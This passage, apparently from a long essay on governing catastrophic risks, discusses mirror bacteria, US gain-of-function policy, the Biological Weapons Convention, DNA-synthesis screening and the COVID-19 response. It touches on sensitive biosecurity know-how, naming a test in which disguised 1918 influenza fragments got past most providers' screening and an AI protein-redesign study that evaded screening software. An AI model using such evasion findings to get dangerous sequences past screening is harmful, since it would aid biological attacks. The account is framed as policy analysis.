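Scientists would have to stop working toward mirror life for good. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, though chemists have made individual mirror molecules for decades.

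In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria. Their article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), came with a 299-page technical report. The signatories included the geneticists George Church and Craig Venter, along with immunologists and ecologists. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some of the group had spent years working towards mirror life. Five years earlier, the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million to projects that aimed to build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

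The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how synthetic biologists lost enthusiasm for mirror life after discussing it with scientists outside their field. At Asilomar, by contrast, nearly all the participants were molecular biologists.

Their argument is that immune systems, viruses and predators recognise bacteria largely through molecules whose shapes fit together, and a mirror molecule often does not fit. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026) warns that the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might have little effect on a mirror bacterium, and that immune systems in people, other animals and plants might fail to respond to it, so it could cause severe infections in many species. Most existing antibiotics would probably not work either. Chemists could make mirror antibiotics, but these would be much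 less effective without help from the patient's immune system.

The 38 scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe, and they asked funders not to support attempts. They also rejected the use of deliberately weakened organisms, the solution that had worked for recombinant DNA. One escaped bacterium in 100 million was tolerable when the worst likely outcome was a local infection, but it would not be if a single survivor could adapt and spread throughout the biosphere.

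The scientists put the creation of mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years away. James Smith, one of them, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate it would cost $500 million to $1 billion. But progress on the components continues. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported an artificial, non-mirror cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations.

### What institutions have done, and what critics doubt

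Institutions have responded quickly for a technology that does not exist. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a worldwide moratorium. Scientists have met to discuss it in Paris, Manchester and, in September 2026, Singapore. The US National Academies also held a workshop, which they say the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested. Smith directs that fund, so some of this activity comes from the people who gave the original warning.

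In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. This first binding rule took 19 months, applies in only one country and does not cover privately funded work. There is still no working test for mirror life. UA.News' *Scientists propose method for detecting mirror life* reports that British researchers have suggested one based on the light that samples give off, but nobody has yet shown that it works, and even a perfect test would find mirror bacteria only after somebody had made them.

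Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would infect people easily. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers consider the effect uncertain, because reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but make some ways of infecting cells harder. Many ordinary pathogens must attach to molecules on a host's cells, and a mirror bacterium might be unable to do so. Smith replies that it only has to grow to cause harm. A mirror bacterium could also find less food than other bacteria, since it could not use many ordinary nutrients. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* counters that a population without predators might still expand on scarce food.

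Experiments cannot fully settle these disputes. Researchers could use mice in a sealed laboratory to test whether recombinant DNA had the effects people feared, but nobody can observe how a mirror bacterium behaves without making one. Some claims about mirror bacteria, such as that they would spread unchecked through ecosystems, are therefore extrapolations. But even someone who thinks the warning has only a one-in-ten chance of being right has good reason not to make mirror bacteria, because people would lose so little by giving them up.

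We would lose much more if a ban covered mirror molecules too. The body's enzymes cannot easily break these molecules down, so drugs made from them can last longer. One such drug, etelcalcetide, treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Mirror bacteria might one day have produced such drugs cheaply, but chemists can already make many of them without bacteria.

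Almost everyone in the debate therefore wants to prevent mirror organisms and allow mirror molecules. They disagree about how many of the steps in between to restrict, since the same tools can be used to make both. The Straits Times article, by scientists at the National University of Singapore, suggests increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a self-replicating cell. This makes more sense than one early cut-off, which would stop a lot of harmless work, but someone in each country would have to keep track of the research.

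### When restraint is harder

Both groups of scientists had unusually favourable conditions for a pause. Only a few laboratories could do the work. In 1974 many researchers still had to ask colleagues for plasmids, so their colleagues could see what they were planning. Making a mirror bacterium would probably take a large, expensive project, which would be hard to hide from other specialists.

The scientists also had little money to lose. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Boyer and Cohen signed the 1974 letter themselves. Stanford applied for a patent on their method that November, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, but nobody yet had a product to sell. AI companies that pause give up far more money. The scientists could also say fairly clearly what work they were giving up, which was two kinds of experiment for recombinant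 DNA and the creation of a self-replicating cell for mirror life.

These conditions could weaken for mirror life long before the need for restraint ends. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect that some people may still pursue it because they reject the warning, think they can control the risk or want a weapon. They recommend that the United States commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying, and involve China early. This is sound advice, because an American programme would give rivals a reason to start their own, and making a second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first.

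Research that makes viruses more transmissible lacked most of these advantages. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, then resumed. Many virologists thought the experiments would help prevent a pandemic, so they thought stopping was dangerous too. Many laboratories could also use the methods, and there is no obvious boundary between ordinary virology and the dangerous kind.

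The American government has struggled to draw that boundary ever since. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The first of these followed the bird flu dispute within months, but it did not settle what researchers could do.

The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work with a biological agent that has a substantial risk of producing at least one of seven outcomes, and that could also do serious harm to society:

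- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Researchers judge their own proposals first. If a project might qualify, a single independent body will review it before any agency can fund it. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals researchers declared harmless. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The review body is due by 18 October 2026 and guidance for institutions by 17 November. A suspension that President Trump ordered in May 2025 stays in force until the new system is running. His order called for the policy within 120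 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, so the policy arrived more than ten months late.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy's broad categories will impede the response to future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy, including its clause on mirror organisms. In a later essay, *Headwinds and harm*, he supports studying dangerous natural viruses but not making new ones. He challenges critics to name one case in which making such viruses helped develop a test, drug or vaccine.

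The objection is strongest for borderline experiments. For instance, scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so they can test vaccines, which changes the hosts it can infect. Under the policy, such work is banned only if it could also cause serious harm to society, so whether it is allowed depends largely on how reviewers interpret that condition. Wain-Hobson's challenge is stronger against experiments like those of 2011, where the danger is clear and the practical benefit is still disputed.

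Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and stopping the work at all American institutions would require new legislation. Other governments can still fund the same experiments.

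## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors, and the screening of DNA orders

Rules on research grants cannot stop a government that wants to use disease as a weapon. Almost every government has promised not to do so under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a summary by the treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, lists 189 member states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Israel has not signed, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified.

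Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. They must destroy any they have and may not help anyone else get them. Whether something counts as a weapon depends largely on its purpose. For example, a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but only in amounts the work justifies.

### Why the treaty has no inspectors

The treaty has no inspectors partly for political reasons. In 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons. His advisers thought the weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors, and the United States lost little by accepting a treaty without them because it had already decided to disarm.

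A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where either side may have a veto or an ally with one. Russia did both in 2022, when it accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. The consultations did not resolve the dispute, and only Russia and China voted for an investigation in the Security Council.

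Biology is also hard to inspect. Unlike plutonium, bacteria multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day if its food lasted. A state could therefore destroy its stock before an inspection and grow it back from a vial. The same equipment can also make either vaccines or weapons.

Inspection can still work if inspectors have enough power. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals needed, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, and after a senior official defected that August, it admitted putting them into weapons. The inspectors needed four years even though they could go almost anywhere in the defeated country.

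In January 1946 the American government published a report by George Merck, who had overseen its wartime biological programme. He warned that many countries could develop biological weapons without vast spending or huge factories. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned their use in war, but the first binding rule against possessing them came 29 years after Merck's warning. Eighty years after the warning, there is still no working way to check that countries comply.

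### A secret programme behind a civilian front

The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and expanded its own weapons programme soon after signing it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. At its height the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, and he had little reason to change his mind because there were no inspectors in either country.

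In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year, but some respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. The team publicly proved the violation in 1994, 15 years after the leak, when it reported that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

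Defectors revealed the scale of the programme, among them Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the institutes and fled to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories. The American government has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

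### The failed protocol

In 1995 members began to negotiate, in the BWC Ad Hoc Group, a protocol that would add verification to the treaty. One draft would have required each country to declare its biological defence programmes every year to a new international organisation. Later drafts added visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that it would not catch a government determined to cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection has some merit, since the Soviet government, which disguised Biopreparat as a drug business, would also have filed false declarations. But investigators can compare declarations with import records and defectors' accounts, and they exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme this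 way.

Two months after the rejection, somebody began posting anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, although a later scientific review found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, international inspections would have been a poor defence against him.

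The BWC's secretariat has four staff posts, up from three before 2022, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has roughly 500 staff. BWC members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks, but nobody checks the reports and many countries send none. As of September 2025, the most countries to report in a single year was 113, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit.

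### The talks in 2026

In 2022 members put verification back on the agenda by setting up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group works by consensus, so any government can block a decision. It missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. At their annual three-day meeting, members then could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. They closed the meeting on the first day, according to the BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

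Richard Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings for many years, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that most delegations at the August 2026 session broadly supported the draft report, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also caused some of the delay by questioning references to legally binding measures and opposing contributions from non-member bodies, such as the European Union, to a proposed fund for scientific cooperation.

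Delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, when the session closed, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close they were to success, because no country is bound by any paragraph until everyone accepts the whole report. Some of the remaining disputes are decades old. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the one over trade, in which some states want easier access to biological materials and technology and others insist on their right to refuse exports that might contribute to weapons. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

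The group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. The annual meeting on 14–16 December is due to set dates for the next review conference, which must be held in 2027.

Even a successful session would not provide inspectors. The BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which negotiators have since revised, recommends another working group to develop verification measures. That group would report to the following review conference, expected in 2032, when the treaty will have been in force for 57 years. The secretariat would grow from four staff to seven. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wants the 2027 conference to put some of the other measures into effect immediately.

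Russia says it wants more than this. Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO* reports that in September Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called for a legally binding protocol with effective verification. Delegations disagree about whether every measure has to be legally binding or voluntary ones would also help, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Under a consensus rule, a government that insists on a complete protocol can block smaller steps as effectively as one that opposes verification.

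The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged uses of biological weapons without the Security Council's approval. According to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked in October for a review of the rules for such investigations, which the General Assembly approved in 1990. The request seems reasonable because methods of identifying germs have changed a lot since then. But a review would also give governments a chance to weaken investigations that none of them can currently veto.

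### Controlling what people can buy

The treaty binds governments, but small groups have also tried to make biological weapons. In 1990, members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin around Tokyo. In 1993 they released anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building. Nobody is known to have developed botulism or anthrax from these attacks. Later genetic tests matched the anthrax to a practically harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The cult had money, scientists and years to work, but it used the wrong strain, had trouble with its equipment and had few people with the right practical experience.

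DNA synthesis could remove one of these obstacles, the difficulty of getting hold of a dangerous organism. Researchers send a genetic sequence to a company, which builds the DNA and mails it to them. In 2002 scientists in New York reported making infectious poliovirus from DNA they had ordered this way. In 2018 a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA costing about $100,000. These were skilled virologists, and a beginner with the same DNA would probably have failed. But their work showed that locking up samples no longer fully controls who can obtain a virus.

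Companies that make DNA are a good place to control access, because there are far fewer of them than laboratories and most customers cannot easily do without them. Synthetic DNA is a little like enriched uranium in this respect. But many dangerous microbes also exist in nature or in laboratory freezers, and screening DNA orders does not stop people from getting them there. Screening helps most with viruses that are otherwise very hard to obtain, such as smallpox, whose only known samples are in two guarded laboratories.

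### How a company screens an order

Software first compares the ordered sequence with a database of genes from known organisms, including lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. It looks for similar sequences as well as exact copies, and usually also compares the protein that the DNA would produce. If the best match is to something dangerous, a biologist examines the order. The match may be harmless. For example, the anthrax bacterium shares many ordinary genes with relatives that live in soil.

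The company also checks the customer. Staff confirm that the person and the institution exist, that the delivery address makes sense and that the buyer has a legitimate use for the DNA. They can ask for evidence of safety approval, refuse the order or contact the authorities. This check is essential because the same gene may be going to a vaccine laboratory or to somebody with no good reason to want it.

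Most alarms are false or involve legitimate researchers, but checking them costs money. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, 2 per cent of them raise an alarm and each alarm takes $100 of a biologist's time. The company then spends $200,000 a year on checking alarms, or $2 per order. That is 0.4 per cent of the price of a $500 order, but 10 per cent of a $20 one. DNA has become much cheaper to make, while a biologist's time has not. Customers also dislike delays, so a competitor that skips the checks can be cheaper and faster. Screening is therefore an example of non-market safety, since the company pays for it and everybody else gets the benefit.

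Screening also creates two problems of secrecy. Drug companies do not want outsiders to see their designs, and a detailed list of dangerous sequences could help the people it is meant to stop. SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation, offers a free system that hides both. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The company's software converts a piece of the order into a number, h, and disguises it by raising it to a secret random power, r. It sends out only hʳ.
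2. Separate servers raise this to their own secret power, k, and return hʳᵏ.
3. The company's software removes r, which leaves hᵏ.
4. The database stores each dangerous sequence, d, only in the form dᵏ. If hᵏ equals dᵏ, the piece is on the list.

The calculation uses arithmetic in which powers are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can work back from hʳ to the order or from dᵏ to the list. Several servers each hold part of k, so breaking into one does not reveal the whole key. A user could still test guesses against the list, so the operators have to limit and monitor queries. The company also still has to check the customer, because encryption does not do that.

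### Who screens, and who has to

Several large companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members agree to screen both orders and customers. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world market. Other companies may screen less or not at all, and a buyer turned down by one company can try another. Market share also does not measure how well the members screen. In 2024 a group led by Kevin Esvelt reported a test, carried out with the FBI's knowledge, in which 36 of 38 providers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The fragments were harmless as delivered, but the result suggests that many companies' screening was easy to evade at the time.

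At the start of 2026, no country had a general law requiring every provider to screen. The United States published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration adopted a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they had still not published a new version at the start of 2026. Even the original framework would not have covered companies that sell only to privately funded customers. A Senate bill introduced in early 2026 by Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would close this gap by having the Commerce Department require providers to screen.

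Britain issued guidance in October 2024 that asks companies to screen DNA orders but does not oblige them to. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty throughout the European Union. The proposal also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. The Act cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. Companies have had no general legal duty to screen in the more than two decades since the poliovirus experiment of 2002.

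A national rule would help even if other countries did not follow. American and European researchers buy a large share of the world's synthetic DNA, so requiring them to buy from companies that screen orders would give foreign suppliers a reason to screen too, somewhat as the ozone treaty's trade limits did for countries outside it. The rule would have less effect on suppliers with enough customers elsewhere.

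### A gap that companies repaired together

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that screening software often missed. The team had told the software's makers and the American government long before publishing. Competing companies then worked with the researchers for months to develop and test improvements, which they distributed before the problem became public. Computer security specialists handle serious flaws in widely used software the same way.

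The improved tools caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences that computer models rated most likely to work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been harmful. The journal agreed to an unusual arrangement in which IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and decides which researchers may see it.

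This response was quick by the standards of the biological weapons talks, and it did not need a treaty. It depended on a small group of companies that already screened orders and were willing to help one another. The improvements made no difference at companies that do not screen, and screening software still works poorly on proteins that resemble nothing in its database. Companies also have no routine way to warn one another about suspicious customers. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a system to share such information, which would make it harder for a rejected buyer to buy from another supplier.

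## COVID-19: preparedness on paper and in practice

The hospitals, health ministries and vaccine makers that faced COVID-19 would also do most of the work of stopping an engineered germ if somebody released one. The pandemic is therefore the best recent evidence of how well the world responds once prevention has failed. Scientists and intelligence agencies disagree about whether the virus passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city with the first known cases. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it asked for.

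### The first ten weeks

WHO's member states asked for an independent review of the response, which Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, chaired. Their report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), credits doctors in Wuhan with noticing the unusual pneumonia quickly. The city's health commission warned hospitals on 30 December 2019. By the next day WHO had heard of the outbreak by three separate routes, one of them an email from Taiwan's disease agency, and on 5 January it alerted all governments. The next steps took longer:

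| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From Wuhan's first public bulletin to China's confirmation that the virus spread between people | 31 December – 20 January | 20 |
| From the first near-complete genome sequence to the publication of a genome | 2 – 11 January | 9 |
| From the first meeting of WHO's emergency committee to the declaration of an international emergency | 22 – 30 January | 8 |
| From that declaration to WHO calling the outbreak a pandemic | 30 January – 11 March | 41 |

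The Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, when the committee was split. It also argues that WHO should have told governments to assume from the start that the virus spread between people, as new respiratory germs often do. This would cause some false alarms, but here it could have saved almost three weeks.

Even short delays matter because infections multiply. If infections double every 5 days without intervention, a delay of 8 days triples them, and a delay of 41 days multiplies them by about 300.

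The longest delay came after WHO declared the emergency. At that point there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, and WHO's committee said strong measures could still interrupt the spread. Most governments did little until March, and the Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It thinks governments underestimated the threat and that waiting seemed less burdensome to them than acting. An earlier declaration would probably have changed little by itself, since so few governments acted on the one WHO made.

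South Korea, Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore and New Zealand were among the countries that acted early and kept deaths low in the first year. Several Asian governments had reorganised their health agencies after a related virus, SARS, killed 774 people in 2003. The Panel compared 28 countries, which it picked partly for their very good or very bad results, and explanations for success are easy to find afterwards. But early action should help in any case, because infections keep doubling while an outbreak is unchecked.

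SARS was arguably the first credible warning of a modern pandemic. It pushed governments to finish rewriting the International Health Regulations, which since 2007 have required them to report dangerous outbreaks of any kind. A binding rule thus took four years, much less than for nuclear weapons or the ozone layer. But 23 years after SARS, governments can still refuse any check on their compliance. They assess their own readiness, and outside evaluators come only by invitation.

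Governments had plenty of advice. The Panel counts 16 reports by at least 11 high-level panels and commissions between the 2009 flu pandemic and COVID-19, and finds that most of their recommendations were never carried out. In 2016 one commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. The pandemic was expected to cost the world $10 trillion in lost output by the end of 2021. Preventing 1 per cent of that loss would have covered the extra spending for 22 years.

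### The index that put America first

In October 2019, weeks before the outbreak, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100. Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each country, such as whether it had a plan for epidemics. The questions covered prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th. Both of the top-ranked countries later lost a far larger share of their populations to COVID-19 than New Zealand did.

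If preparedness saves lives, countries with higher preparedness scores should have lower death rates. Early studies found the opposite. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which counted deaths up to July 2020, reported a weak positive correlation of 0.31. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at major European Union countries and the United Kingdom and found a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021. The early correlation was positive because the virus had reached some well-prepared countries first.

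Raw death counts are also misleading because better-equipped countries record more of their deaths. Suppose two countries each lose 10,000 people, but one records 9,000 of the deaths and the other 1,000. The country with better laboratories will appear to have been hit nine times as hard. Richer countries also have more old people, who were much more likely to die if infected.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They estimated each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and divided them by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A country with 20,000 excess deaths, where American rates would predict 10,000, gets a ratio of 2. The correlation between scores and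 excess death rates was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. At a given level of income, a country that scored 5 points higher had a ratio about 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

This is the best evidence in the Index's favour, but it has several weaknesses. The result disappeared when the team used excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. Many poor countries register few of their deaths, so their figures come largely from statistical models and depend heavily on which model is used. The main test also used the 2021 edition, published during the pandemic, and some of the authors worked for one of the Index's publishers. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found a similar reversal after adjusting for missing data and age, though its estimate for deaths after 300 days was barely distinguishable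 from no effect.

Other careful studies are less favourable. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and adjusted for many more factors, including altitude, body weight and air pollution. It found no meaningful association between the 2019 Index, or any other preparedness score, and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the study analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. That suggests the Index partly measures how rich and well run a country is. However, with 59 countries split into two groups, the study could easily have missed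 a modest effect, and it left out most of the poorest countries.

The Index probably gives some indication of which countries would cope, but even the most favourable worldwide result, a correlation of −0.39, accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between countries.

### What a better measure would need

Much of the Index recorded whether a country had a plan, a law or a laboratory, which is easier to check than whether they would work under pressure. The Panel recommends regular drills and more attention to how systems perform under stress. The Index did include an indicator for practising response plans, but Ledesma and colleagues found that its correlation with deaths was only −0.12. This weak correlation doesn't show that drills are useless, because a country could earn credit for a drill that went badly. To measure preparedness through drills, an evaluator would have to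 grade how well each country performed.

Averages can also hide a fatal weakness. A country that scores 90 in five equally weighted categories and 0 in the sixth averages 75, almost as high as the top score in the 2021 edition. The United States ranked first overall in 2019 despite scoring zero for public confidence in government. Countries also lost points in the Index for having restricted travel during earlier outbreaks, although closing the border was a large part of New Zealand's success.

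Testing a measure of capacity also requires good data on harm, and the institutions being graded often collect that data themselves. A country that gets better at detecting harm may record more of it, and so appear to have become more dangerous.

### Trust and competent government

Some of the strongest predictors of deaths were in the Index's category for a country's wider risk environment. Ledesma and colleagues found that deaths had a correlation of −0.60 with government effectiveness and −0.37 with public confidence in government. The correlation with emergency response operations, which sound more relevant, was −0.03.

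Bollyky and colleagues found that countries whose people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. In middle- and high-income countries, trust was also associated with higher vaccination rates. They estimate that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust, the world might have had 13 per cent fewer infections in the case of trust in government, and 40 per cent fewer in the case of trust in other people. Both estimates assume that trust itself reduces infections.

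That assumption is doubtful. People may trust a government because it is competent, so its competence could be what saves lives. The evidence on trust in other people is also mixed. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower death rates where social trust was higher. But *Fear of COVID-19 is associated with trust, subjective numeracy* cites a study of 127 countries in which trust in government and science was associated with fewer deaths, while trust in society was associated with more. One suggested reason is that people who trusted others wrongly relied on them to stay at home when ill. The case for competent government is stronger but less useful as advice, since no health ministry can fix an ineffective state in time for the next outbreak.

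### Vaccines in eleven months

Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after Chinese scientists made the virus's genome public. The United States followed on 11 December. Russia and China had approved vaccines earlier, but before large trials had shown that they worked. In April 2020, experts considered 12 to 18 months an optimistic timeline for a vaccine. The fastest vaccine developed until then, for mumps, had taken about four years.

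Scientists had done much of the work behind the COVID-19 vaccines before the pandemic. They had spent decades on vaccines for HIV, Ebola and cancer, and research on SARS and a related virus, MERS, had shown which viral protein to target. According to the Panel, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a non-profit founded in 2017 after an Ebola epidemic, was sponsoring the Moderna and Oxford vaccines by 20 January 2020.

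Governments then removed most of the financial risk. A vaccine for a disease that may never spread is an example of non-market safety, because a firm can spend heavily on it and find no buyers. By November 2020, one American agency had committed $14 billion to developing, making and buying COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. Backing several candidates made sense even though some were likely to fail. If each has a one-in-three chance of working and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91 per cent.

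The money also let companies overlap the stages of their trials and prepare factories before knowing whether the vaccines worked, steps they would normally take in sequence. The final stage of a trial has to continue until enough volunteers fall ill, which happened sooner because of the epidemic. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. Once 170 of them had caught COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, the company could calculate that the vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases.

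### Why the doses went to rich countries

Although a vaccine design can help every country at once, each dose can go to only one person. Rich countries signed contracts early, often before anyone knew which vaccine would work, and by spring 2021 several had secured enough doses to cover their populations twice. At that time, fewer than 1 per cent of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

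To prevent this, WHO and its partners had set up COVAX in April 2020. The joint purchasing scheme aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Development and Cooperation's *Why February 2020 became the month of lost opportunities* reports that COVAX had received 70 million by the end of May 2021, enough to give two doses to 35 million people. It delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022.

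COVAX lacked money when the early contracts were being signed, so its orders came after those of richer buyers. It also depended heavily on vaccine made in India, where a surge of cases cut exports in 2021. WHO had set up a pool for sharing manufacturing knowledge, but a year later the pool had received no contributions. Even with the patents and know-how, factories would have taken time to build, which is why the Panel wanted production capacity in poorer regions before the next pandemic.

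By mid-2021 rich countries were vaccinating healthy young adults while most old people in poor countries were unvaccinated, even though an infected 75-year-old was several hundred times as likely to die as an infected 25-year-old. Voters expect a government to protect its own people first. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year, and that faster distribution to poor countries would have prevented many more. Each country's safety also depends partly on vaccination elsewhere, since new variants can arise wherever the virus keeps spreading.

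### New rules and an unsigned treaty

In June 2024 governments amended the International Health Regulations, and the changes took effect in September 2025. WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than its existing emergency declaration. In early 2020 the existing declaration was the strongest warning WHO could legally give, but many people waited for WHO to use the word "pandemic". WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before an outbreak has spread widely, if the risk that it will is high. But governments might again wait for the higher declaration before acting. A new committee will oversee how countries apply the regulations, but it cannot punish them, and WHO still needs a country's consent to send investigators. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

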